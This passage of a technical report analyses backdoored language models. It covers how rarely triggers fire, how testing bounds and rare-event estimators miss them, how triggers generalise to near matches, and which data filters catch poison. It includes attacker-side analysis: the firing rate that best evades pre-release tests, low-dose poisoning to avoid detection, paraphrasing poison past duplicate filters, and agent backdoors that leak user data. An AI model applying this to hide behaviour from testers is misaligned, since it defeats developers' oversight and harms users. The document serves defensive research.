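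All this assumes that someone knows the excess loss, which would require the true probabilities of every next token in human text. In practice, a developer can only compare the suspect model with a reference model, which is also imperfect. If the suspect model is better than the reference by g nats per token outside the trigger, and its overall loss is higher by d, the backdoor's share of the loss is d + g. The ceiling for t = 99% becomes:

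v ≤ (d + g) / 4.6

The developer can measure d but not g. If d is 0.001 and g is 0.05, the trigger could occur as often as once in 90 tokens. An attacker who controls training can increase g by training for longer or starting from a better model. The poisoned model might even score higher in the comparison. For example, Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model outscored the clean fine-tuned one on knowledge tests.

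### Testing with random requests

If a model produces the payload on a share r of random requests, the probability that k independent requests all come back clean is (1 − r)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the ceiling at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3 / k

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 firings per million requests. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still have up to 300,000 firings a day.

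This ceiling has been known for decades, and medical statisticians call it the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stress that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the same method as well established in mechanical and electrical engineering.

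Recent AI research also uses this bound. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, and limits this claim to the mixture of cases tested. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives a ceiling of 0.00053% for models that made no errors in a million maths problems. This ceiling is 5.3/k rather than 3/k, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence.

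The formula counts only failures that the tester recognises. If a judge catches half of all payloads, 10,000 clean results are consistent with up to 600 firings per million. A trigger with a subtle payload, such as a plausible but wrong answer, could therefore fire much more often than the formula indicates.

Restarting the count after a failure also invalidates the guarantee. A model that fires on 300 requests per million has a 5% chance of getting through 10,000 requests without firing, so a tester who keeps restarting will see it pass after about 20 attempts on average.

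In practice, developers find failures, fix them and carry on testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for this case on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that has not appeared before. The bound holds at every step simultaneously, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop testing whenever it is low enough. It covers all unseen failures together, which makes it more useful against an attacker who plants many triggers than a bound on the most common unseen failure alone, because each failure could be rare even if unseen failures overall were not.

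For agents that work in several steps, the limit on the whole task depends not only on the limit for each attempt but also on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps, each tested ten times without a success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these tests show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts at individual steps, but they show this for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

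### How the ceilings compare

The three ceilings use different units, so the next table converts them to requests of 500 tokens, for a backdoor with t = 90% and q = 0. The conversion holds if requests resemble the training text and contain the trigger at most once.

| Ceiling | Assumption | Highest visit frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Data budget | 250 injected examples, 260 billion clean tokens | 1 request in 19 million |
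| Loss budget | Excess loss below 0.001 nats per token | 1 request in 5 |
| Testing | 10,000 requests without a payload | 1 request in 3,000 |

For someone who can only post text on the web, the data budget is by far the tightest limit. It implies that accidental firings will be too rare for ordinary tests to find. The loss budget is so loose that a developer would probably notice the payload long before any change in the loss. For an attacker who edits the weights, only the loss and testing limits remain, and testing is the tighter one.

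A random test also counts false activations, so a clean result limits the two kinds of firing together.

### Triggers that do not depend on chance

The ceilings apply when a trigger occurs by chance in text or requests like those used to calculate them. An attacker can instead type the trigger into every request they send. If t is 90%, a thousand such requests produce about 900 payloads, even if the trigger occurs naturally once in 60 billion tokens.

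Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden, which is easier if the trigger rarely occurs naturally. The attacker could perhaps put the trigger in a web page or document that an agent reads, instead of writing to the model directly.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example to show why an average rate is not enough. Suppose a hidden variable equals one in a share r of campaigns, and every attempt in those campaigns succeeds while every attempt elsewhere fails. A single attempt in a new campaign succeeds with probability r. Two attempts in that campaign both succeed with probability r as well, whereas the probability would be r² if attempts were independent. A trigger works like this hidden variable, except that the attacker can set it to one.

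Their bound therefore requires a limit on the success probability after every possible history, rather than on average. It also requires that the probabilities in real use not exceed those measured in testing. They call this second requirement the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it.

A trigger condition can also become common only after release. Suppose a backdoor fires when the prompt says the current year is a particular future year. Ordinary test requests never meet this condition, and few prompts in the clean training data do. All three ceilings may then be very low and still be correct for the text they are based on. Once that year begins, every request to a system that includes the date in its prompt will meet the condition.

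Models can learn to respond to a stated year. In *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the bad Terminator from the first. The researchers call this an inductive backdoor because the model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising rather than memorising.

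This is a problem for the data budget in particular. If the training data contains only benevolent goals, then m, the number of examples where the payload follows the trigger, is zero, and the counting model predicts that the backdoor can't exist.

Some hidden behaviour may have no fixed trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* distinguishes secret loyalties that need a password from those in which the model always pursues a hidden goal. The second kind has no trigger string whose frequency could be counted. How often the model acts on its goal would depend on the situations it encounters, and tests may include few of the situations in which it would act.

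### Estimating outputs too rare to observe

Ruling out a rate above one in a billion by random testing takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate such rates with less computation, partly because a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They suggest building an input distribution that gives every possible real input a nonzero probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

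With the test models' 48,262-token vocabulary, a given three-token trigger has about a 1 in 110 trillion chance of appearing at a given position in uniformly random text. The experiments covered outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so this trigger would be about 100,000 times rarer than the rarest of them.

The experiments used small transformers with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true rates came from 4.3 billion random samples, but each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

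Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the output more common and corrects for the alteration. If the original distribution is p and the altered one is g, each input x that produces the output counts as p(x)/g(x) instead of 1. For example, if one in a million inputs from p produces the output and half the inputs from g do, each success counts on average as two millionths, so the average over all samples from g is again one in a million.

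The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the output. They record the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them, and calculate how much of that distribution falls in the region that would produce the output. The better of the two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns about 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

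| Method | Average loss, four-layer model |
|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.62 |
| Activations: normal distribution | 2.48 |
| Activations: QLD | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling: each token altered separately | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling: random walk through whole inputs | 1.48 |

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Even the best method is therefore rough, but it is clearly better than guessing.

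Importance sampling is weak against a secret trigger because it has to find inputs that produce the output. Both versions use gradients to look for token changes that would make the output more likely. If the trigger has an effect only when complete, there may be no gradient to follow. For instance, the attention heads that respond to Gaperon's three-word trigger had almost no effect when its tokens were scrambled.

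Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. This is one reason they remain interested in methods based on activations, even though those methods performed worse.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros by fitting a formula to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead used a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero.

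They also proposed a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

The new method was less biased than QLD, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. But when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, QLD did better because of this bias. A safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real failure might reasonably prefer QLD.

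Both studies used models without planted triggers. Methods based on activations might do worse on a backdoor, because they extrapolate from activations on ordinary inputs. If a trigger produces activations unlike those, the fitted distribution may give them far too little probability. Parulekar and Liu already attribute some of their severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average output from its weights, without sampling. This is more efficient than random sampling, but only for wide, simple networks whose weights are still random. Networks acquire backdoors through training or editing, so the result does not yet apply to backdoored networks.

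### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An output can also be rare because the model samples its tokens at random, so the same harmless-looking prompt might produce a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always used the most likely token, and with 74.0% at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request.

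The team then used importance sampling, drawing answers from a version of the model they had steered towards harmful output. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of 10,000 ordinary ones.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights instead, and test the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates had an error within about 1.2 orders of magnitude. They also tested the random-walk approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

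These methods hold the prompt fixed, so they address a different risk than a backdoor poses. One answer is usually enough to produce the payload when the prompt contains the trigger, but without the trigger the payload may have almost no chance of appearing, however many answers someone samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider both kinds of rarity. For each query in a test set, they measure the probability p that the model shows some unwanted behaviour, even if a single try doesn't produce it. They then use the ten highest values of p to forecast the highest in a much larger set. They assume that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

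For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 6.1 at 10,000 queries and 4.1 at 100,000, so the forecast probabilities are about 0.2% and 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecast was too low 72% of the time.

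The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The team did not study what happens when the distributions differ, but notes that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

A backdoor could make the forecast wrong even without such a shift. The method works when risk rises smoothly from typical queries to the worst ones, but a trigger can make the probability jump from almost zero to almost one. If none of the 1,000 test queries contains the trigger, their ten highest values contain no information about that jump.

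## Do backdoors fire only on their intended trigger?

When researchers test a backdoor on inputs that resemble its trigger, some of those inputs usually set it off too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever a short fixed phrase precedes the question, and notes that a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor. If similar phrases also work, a rough guess may be enough, and ordinary users are more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

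### Why similar inputs work

A poisoned training set contains copies of the trigger and a lot of ordinary text, but usually very little text that partly matches the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a five-word phrase, and one of its words never occurs in the clean data. A model that responds to the whole phrase and a model that responds to that word alone can have the same training loss, so the training objective does not favour either.

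Clean training data can narrow the range of inputs that fire a backdoor. Each time an input similar to the trigger occurs in the clean data, it trains the model to continue normally, just as natural occurrences of the trigger itself counteract the poison. We should therefore expect a backdoor to spread mainly to similar inputs that are rare in the clean data.

How often the backdoor fires by accident also depends on how common those inputs are in use. Let v(x) be the share of requests that are identical to x, and a(x) the probability that the model produces the payload in response. The share of all requests that set off the backdoor without containing the trigger is then:

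F = Σₓ v(x) × a(x), summed over all x without the trigger

Near-trigger accuracy measures a(x) for a few inputs that the researchers chose, while a test on ordinary requests estimates F. A backdoor can respond to many similar phrases and still almost never fire by accident if users rarely type those phrases.

### Which part of the trigger does the model recognise?

Lelle examined this with the poisoned adapter that filters prompt injections. The trigger cites a section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that describe internet standards. Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of injections and recorded how often the filter labelled the result harmless. The columns show adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples:

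| Phrase before the injection | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| A different RFC citation, with a section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| An RFC citation without a section | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Another technical authority, with a section | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

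With 50 poisoned examples, the filter responded to almost any RFC citation but rarely to citations of other standards in the same format. Lelle concludes that the model had learned to recognise "RFC" followed by a number, and that the section reference added almost nothing.

The response also broadened as the poison increased. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations changed the filter's label about half as often as the trigger did, and with 25, almost as often. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the phrase and later switches to the simpler feature. The model may instead respond to the same features throughout. The filter outputs whichever label is more likely, so if extra poison strengthens its response to all RFC citations, the weaker matches will eventually change the label too.

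The same trigger had a different effect in Llama 3.2, a model from another family, where the backdoor responded to the first word, "per". Phrases that began with a lowercase "per" set it off 90% of the time and other phrases 5%. Even a random phrase worked if it began with that word. When Lelle gave Qwen a longer trigger made of common English words, the backdoor responded to a narrower range of phrases. It still fired if the verb or ending changed, but not if the capitals did, and none of the other kinds of phrase set it off. We therefore can't predict from the trigger alone which similar inputs will set off the backdoor.

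*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. One of the backdoors requires both a bracketed text trigger and a second trigger, which the researchers kept active during the test. The attack worked 69% of the time, even when the text trigger was written in lowercase or with extra spaces. Two bracketed words that the model had not been trained on worked 48% and 32% of the time, but plain-language paraphrases never worked. A tester could therefore have found this backdoor by trying unrelated words in brackets, but not by trying phrases with the same meaning.

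### Mutated triggers in DNA models

In their DNA models, Koilakos and colleagues changed one or two randomly chosen letters of the trigger and measured how often the model still produced the exact payload:

| Model and trigger | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, CTCF site | 40% | 8% |
| Evo 2, nullomer | 26% | 0% |
| GENERator, CTCF site | 54% | 27% |
| GENERator, nullomer | 86% | 49% |

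GENERator tolerated more mutations, even though its tokens are six letters long and changing one letter replaces the whole token. The remaining two or three tokens may be enough to identify the trigger.

Even a low activation rate can matter, because a trigger has so many near matches. The CTCF trigger in Evo 2 has 19 letters. There are 57 ways to change one of them (19 positions with three alternatives each) and 1,539 ways to change two (171 pairs of positions with nine alternatives each). In random DNA with equally common letters, each of these variants would occur as often as the exact trigger. For every occurrence of the exact trigger, the number of accidental firings would be about:

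57 × 0.40 + 1,539 × 0.08 ≈ 146

The backdoor would therefore fire on near matches far more often than on the trigger itself. Most of the total comes from the 8% figure, so a small error in that figure would change the total a lot. Real DNA is also not random. The exact CTCF trigger occurs three times in Evo 2's training data, while about 0.1 occurrences would be expected by chance. Koilakos and colleagues warn that a common genetic variant inside a CTCF site could set off the backdoor.

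Their fine-tuned adapter for the larger Evo 2 model shows how such leakage depends on the dose. They tested it on natural human sequences that differ from the trigger by up to five letters. The dose here is the share of the 17,196 training windows overlapping CTCF sites that they poisoned:

| Dose | Success with exact trigger | Activation on natural near matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.0% | About 0% |
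| 15% | 88.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 91.4% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 95.6% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 97.2% | 21.4% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 32.0% |

Raising the dose from 20% to 100% of CTCF windows improved the attack by only 8 percentage points but increased leakage by 27. This may be partly because the full dose left no clean windows to show the model what normally follows such sequences, while a 20% dose left four-fifths of them clean.

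The adapter never fired on ordinary DNA, so testing on it would not have revealed this leakage. The figures for near matches may also understate how much they disturb the output, since some outputs at high doses had unusually many As but were not the complete payload.

### Near-trigger accuracy in language models

Souly and colleagues report the same contrast for their Llama model with 100 poisoned examples. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. But it refused only 93% of requests followed by a similar but distinct string, a drop that its perfect clean accuracy did not reveal.

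In Pythia, a few fully poisoned batches lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat and left clean accuracy unchanged. Further training on clean data quickly returned near-trigger accuracy almost to 1, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. The clean text is unlikely to have contained near-triggers, so it probably weakened the backdoor in general, and the model's weaker response to near-triggers disappeared first. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives attackers a reason to poison data earlier in training, because later clean data makes the backdoor harder to detect.

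How often the Llama backdoor would fire in normal use depends on how common harmful requests with a similar string are, as well as on the 7% figure. If they made up one request in a million, the model would comply by accident about once in 14 million requests.

### How many accidental firings is that per million requests?

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) measured false activation on ordinary requests. Their backdoor affects AI agents that can look up stored information about a user and send requests to websites. When the trigger appears, the agent sends that information to the attacker's server.

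Each trigger is one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as the name of an Alzheimer's drug, and can appear anywhere in the request. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 2,500 examples per trigger, mixed with similar examples without the trigger. They then tested the models on 5,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.

The next table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The third column multiplies the rate by a million, and the last column gives the chance that at least one of 1,000 random requests would set off the backdoor.

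| Words in trigger | False activation rate | Accidental firings per million requests | Chance of a firing in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 12,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |

A fifth word made no further difference at this level of precision. The other two models had rates of 1.0% and 0.8% with one word, and 0.1% with four. The lowest figures are rough, because 0.1% of 5,000 requests is only five. Some of the general instructions may also have contained a trigger word by chance, in which case the backdoor worked as intended.

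Even the four-word trigger would probably fire during a fairly small test, but the tester might not notice because the model's visible answer stays helpful. The model's score on a general chat benchmark also fell by less than 1%. To see the leak, the tester would have to inspect the agent's tool calls (its requests to other software).

Longer triggers also worked more reliably. For Qwen, success on triggered requests rose from 94–95% with one word to about 98% with five. But longer triggers have a drawback for the attacker, because a user is much less likely to write five particular words than one. The success rate doesn't reflect this, since it covers only requests that contain all the words. Zhang and Pei chose two or three words for their other experiments.

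The general instructions also differ from the requests the attacker hopes for. Zhang and Pei assume that the attacker advertises the model to a particular group, such as people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's. These users would use the trigger words far more often, and the resulting leaks would count as successes rather than false activations.

### Topics, speakers and inferred conditions

When the trigger is a topic, word counts give a rough idea of how often it comes up. *The Model Plants the Trigger* counted words in three collections of English conversations. One of them, WildChat, consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. The counts below are for WildChat, where a round is one exchange between the user and the model:

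| Word | Rounds per million that contain it |
|---|---|
| python | 39,435 |
| inflation | 2,487 |
| enzyme | 2,068 |
| dormant | 1,929 |
| petrichor | 42 |

"Python" appears in 3.9% of rounds in WildChat, so a backdoor that responded to any mention of it could fire often enough that even a brief test would probably set it off. Word counts vary between collections, and in UltraChat the figure is only 1.0%. They are also only a rough guide to topics, because people can ask about a Python program without naming the language, or mention inflation in passing.

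Combining words makes a trigger much rarer. If "enzyme" and "inflation" occurred independently, they would appear together in about five rounds per million. Zhang and Pei's triggers use words that often occur together, so multiplying the individual frequencies would underestimate how often users write those words together.

Other triggers have no natural word count. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that respond to the speaker, and it cites work in which the trigger is either a set of strings spread over a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model. Souly and colleagues mention a related possibility, that the trigger could be a writing style shared by one social group. Such a backdoor might affect a tiny share of all requests but nearly every request from the people it targets. If none of them takes part in the developer's tests, random testing won't reveal it.

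A date trigger can be rare for years and then apply to every request. An inferred condition, such as the year 1984 in the Terminator experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, is harder to assess. Few users tell a model that it is 1984, but many more must mention the year or George Orwell's novel. The paper's abstract does not report an activation rate or whether a passing mention or a neighbouring year would activate the backdoor, so we cannot estimate how often it would fire in normal use.

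Generalisation can also spread a behaviour so widely that it no longer needs a trigger. In the same paper, a model fine-tuned to use outdated bird names behaved as if it were still the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. A developer could notice this by asking a few ordinary questions, but those questions would probably never meet the 1984 condition.

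### Trigger words that the model writes

In the main attack of *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the model complies with a harmful request if its previous answer contains the word "dormant". The word appears in 1,929 rounds per million in WildChat, 569 in UltraChat and 201 in ChatAlpaca. These figures are upper limits on how often it appears in the model's answers, because in some rounds it may appear only in the user's message.

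The backdoor also needs a harmful request to fire. If 1% of the requests that follow the word were harmful, the WildChat rate would imply at most about 19 accidental firings per million rounds. This estimate counts only the next request, and longer conversations would be riskier if the word still worked many rounds later. At the WildChat rate, a 20-round conversation has a 3.8% chance of containing the word, assuming the rounds are independent. The experiments cover only two-round conversations, so they do not show how long the effect lasts.

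An attacker can get a poisoned model to use the word by choosing the right questions. When asked five hand-picked questions that never mention the word, every poisoned model used it in all 200 trials.

The experiments also indirectly test near-triggers. When a question was meant to elicit "dormant" but the model answered without it, the models refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests that followed, compared with 96% to 100% after an unrelated first question. The refusal rate was lower in nine of the 12 main tests, with the largest gap in Google's Gemma (83% against 99%). The subject of the conversation may therefore have partly set off the backdoor without the word. But the main results don't include refusal rates for unpoisoned models, so some of these failures to refuse may have nothing to do with the poison.

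A model can also repeat trigger words it reads. In Zhang and Pei's attack, the attacker's server can include the trigger words in its reply. If the model then uses them in its answer, the backdoor can fire again on the next request, even if the user never writes them. One accidental firing could therefore lead to several more. Zhang and Pei assume this works when they estimate results for longer conversations, but did not measure it there.

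### The trade-off between reach and concealment

A specific trigger is easier to hide but rarely fires by chance, while a broad one fires more often but is easier to notice. We can calculate the best compromise for an attacker who relies on chance. Suppose a developer runs k random tests and withholds the model if the payload appears even once. A backdoor that fires on a share r of requests passes with a probability of about e^(−rk). If the released model then receives N requests, the expected number of firings, counting a withheld model as zero, is:

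N × r × e^(−rk)

This is highest when r = 1/k, or one firing per k requests. The next table shows the result for 10,000 tests and a billion later requests:

| Firing rate | Chance of passing the tests | Expected firings after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 45 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 990 |

The four-word trigger in the Qwen agent fires by accident on about one request in 1,000, so the 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose it if the developer checked every tool call. If the developer recognised only one payload in 100, those tests would be only as effective as about 100 tests in which every payload was recognised, and the attacker's best rate would rise to one in 100.

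For an attacker who can put the trigger into a request themselves, accidental firings only add to the risk of discovery. They should prefer a trigger that nobody else will use and a backdoor that fires on as few similar inputs as possible, since a defender may search for it deliberately. When Lelle tested 30 poisoned adapters with phrases that included other RFC citations but not the trigger, the results distinguished all 30 from clean adapters. When the phrases included no RFC citations, one measure of suspicious behaviour missed five of the poisoned adapters and the other missed four. All the missed adapters had only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, few enough that the trigger itself worked between 31% and 56% of the time on average.

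Using less poison can therefore hide a backdoor, but it may also make the trigger less reliable. In the DNA adapter, the highest dose without measurable leakage gave a success rate of 76%. Raising the success rate to 91% also caused about one in 20 natural near matches to produce the payload.

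## Can poisoned data be filtered out or its effect bounded?

Developers can try to prevent a backdoor by removing suspicious documents, adding clean ones that contradict the poison, or training in a way that limits how much a few documents can change the model. Most of these defences depend on guessing what the poison looks like.

### How much poison does a filter have to catch?

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it removes. If an attacker gets m documents into the data and the developer wants fewer than s to remain, the recall R must satisfy:

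R > 1 − s/m

Souly and colleagues found that their attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250. A filter needs a recall above 80% to cut 500 poisoned documents to fewer than 100, and above 99% to cut 10,000 to fewer than 100. If the filter has recall R, the attacker needs 1/(1 − R) times as many documents, which is five times as many at a recall of 80% but only about 5% more at a recall of 5%.

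These figures are averages. If a filter caught each document independently, it would need a recall of about 83% to have a 95% chance of leaving fewer than 100 of the 500. But one attacker's documents usually resemble each other, so a filter may well catch nearly all of them or almost none. An average recall of 80% over many attacks could mean that the filter misses every document in one attack out of five.

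Reducing the number of poisoned documents below 100 doesn't guarantee safety. The attack tested by Souly and colleagues may have failed only narrowly at 100, and fine-tuning attacks have worked with as few as 25 examples. The result can also depend on when researchers test the model. In one run by Hu and colleagues with 0.1% poison, the trigger produced the malicious command for 0.2% of prompts right after pretraining, but for 22.5% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. The model probably had to learn to act as an agent before the backdoor could show. Souly and colleagues tested right after pretraining, so they would have missed such a delayed effect.

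Filtering also removes clean data. At 1,680 tokens per document, a dataset of 260 billion tokens has about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly removes 5% of clean documents would discard 7.7 million of them to catch at most 500 poisoned ones. A developer might accept that loss, but nobody could check that many documents by hand.

### Filtering by perplexity, wording or quality

Conspicuous poison is easy to catch. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested its filters on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger is a nonsense word. A filter that compares word counts with those of a normal dataset removed every poisoned sample and no others. A language model told to look for suspicious samples also removed all the poisoned ones. It also removed 6% of the samples without the trigger, because some of those were harmful in other ways.

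A nonsense word stands out in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand samples. In a pretraining set of hundreds of billions of tokens, a huge number of harmless strings, such as usernames and product codes, also occur a few hundred times, so a filter based on word counts would probably produce many more false positives.

A perplexity filter runs each document through a reference language model and removes those the model predicts badly. It can miss poisoned data made of ordinary text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained models to label tweets about AI as negative, using real tweets in which only the labels were wrong.

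A perplexity filter set to discard 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none where the trigger was a topic. Deleting 5% of the data at random would have removed more of the poison. Removing the examples with the highest training loss didn't work either. Both methods failed even though the poison made up 2% to 10% of the data, far more than in most pretraining attacks.

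Wu and colleagues' poisoned data also raised the models' benchmark scores in all 30 combinations of task, model family and scenario tested. A developer who chooses datasets by their effect on scores would therefore have a reason to keep the poisoned data.

Most large training sets also go through quality filters, which remove junk such as menus, spam and broken code. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers checked 164 of its code documents by hand and found errors in 66.5%. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

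These filters check a document's form rather than its correctness. For pages from another tool, a trivial punctuation change raised the survival rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. For three published poisoning attacks, the acceptance rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

Asking a language model to check for errors may not solve this. Six models used the same criteria as the human annotators, but they agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three humans agreed with each other at 0.92 on a similar scale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured whether the faulty text gets through, but they did not measure whether it harms a model trained on it.

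Quality filters can still make an attack harder even if they don't detect any poison. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the Dolma 3 filters alone meant the attacker had to poison about 18 times as many pages. But the filters also discard clean pages, and attackers who know the filtering rules can choose pages that are likely to pass.

### Removing duplicates

Dataset builders also remove exact copies and documents that share most of their short word sequences with another document. This works against an attacker who plants the same page hundreds of times. It loses little clean data, because most of the removed text remains in another copy.

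*Anti-AI in the Wild* includes figures that show how much the removal of exact copies would achieve against three real sources. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl captured 704 pages of faulty or meaningless text from them:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 | 0% |
| Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in endless generated pages | 511 | 495 | 3% |
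| A trap that a blogger built | 179 | 55 | 69% |

Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so there are no exact copies to find. A search for near-copies would catch more if the documents followed a template. But poisoned documents need to share only the trigger and the payload, and a three-word trigger barely changes the similarity between two documents of over 1,000 tokens each.

Rewriting poisoned data can also get it past similarity checks. In one scenario, Wu and colleagues had a language model generate new training examples from poisoned test questions, then removed any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoors still worked on at least 90.33% of triggered inputs.

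### Recording where the data came from

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train a model. They could then filter the data before training and keep a copy to guide later audits. This record is well suited to stopping an insider who slips extra files into the training data. It is less effective against a poisoned comment on a genuine news page, because the record of that page would be accurate and nothing in it would look unusual.

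A record of each document's source is most useful once someone has found one poisoned document, because the model developer can then remove everything else from the same source. The 704 captures came from only three sources, so excluding those would have removed all of the captures and almost no clean data. But Poison Fountain's developer publishes settings that let other website owners forward crawlers to the same service, so its output can appear under many addresses.

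The timing of data collection also helps limit poisoning. Carlini and colleagues proposed a one-day delay for Wikipedia snapshots, which would reduce 500 malicious edits to about 50 if volunteers eventually reverted all 500.

Forethought argues for tracking training data but reports no experiment, so it gives no detection rate. The note predicts that companies will track all training data by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, but says that leading companies were probably relying mainly on auditing the finished model as of January 2026. It also suggests extra caution with data created midway through training, since an attacker with access to the partly trained model could tailor poison to it.

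### Adding clean examples of suspect contexts

Under the counting model, developers can also defend against poisoning by adding documents in which a suspect context continues normally. By the formula for the data budget, keeping the payload's probability at or below 1% against 250 poisoned examples takes 24,750 clean ones. At 1,680 tokens each, that is about 42 million tokens, or 0.016% of a 260-billion-token dataset. The developer loses no clean data, but has to guess the context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token triggers, and covering them all would take about 62 trillion examples. The defence is therefore practical only for a short list of likely triggers, such as future dates, politicians' names or strings that look like system commands.

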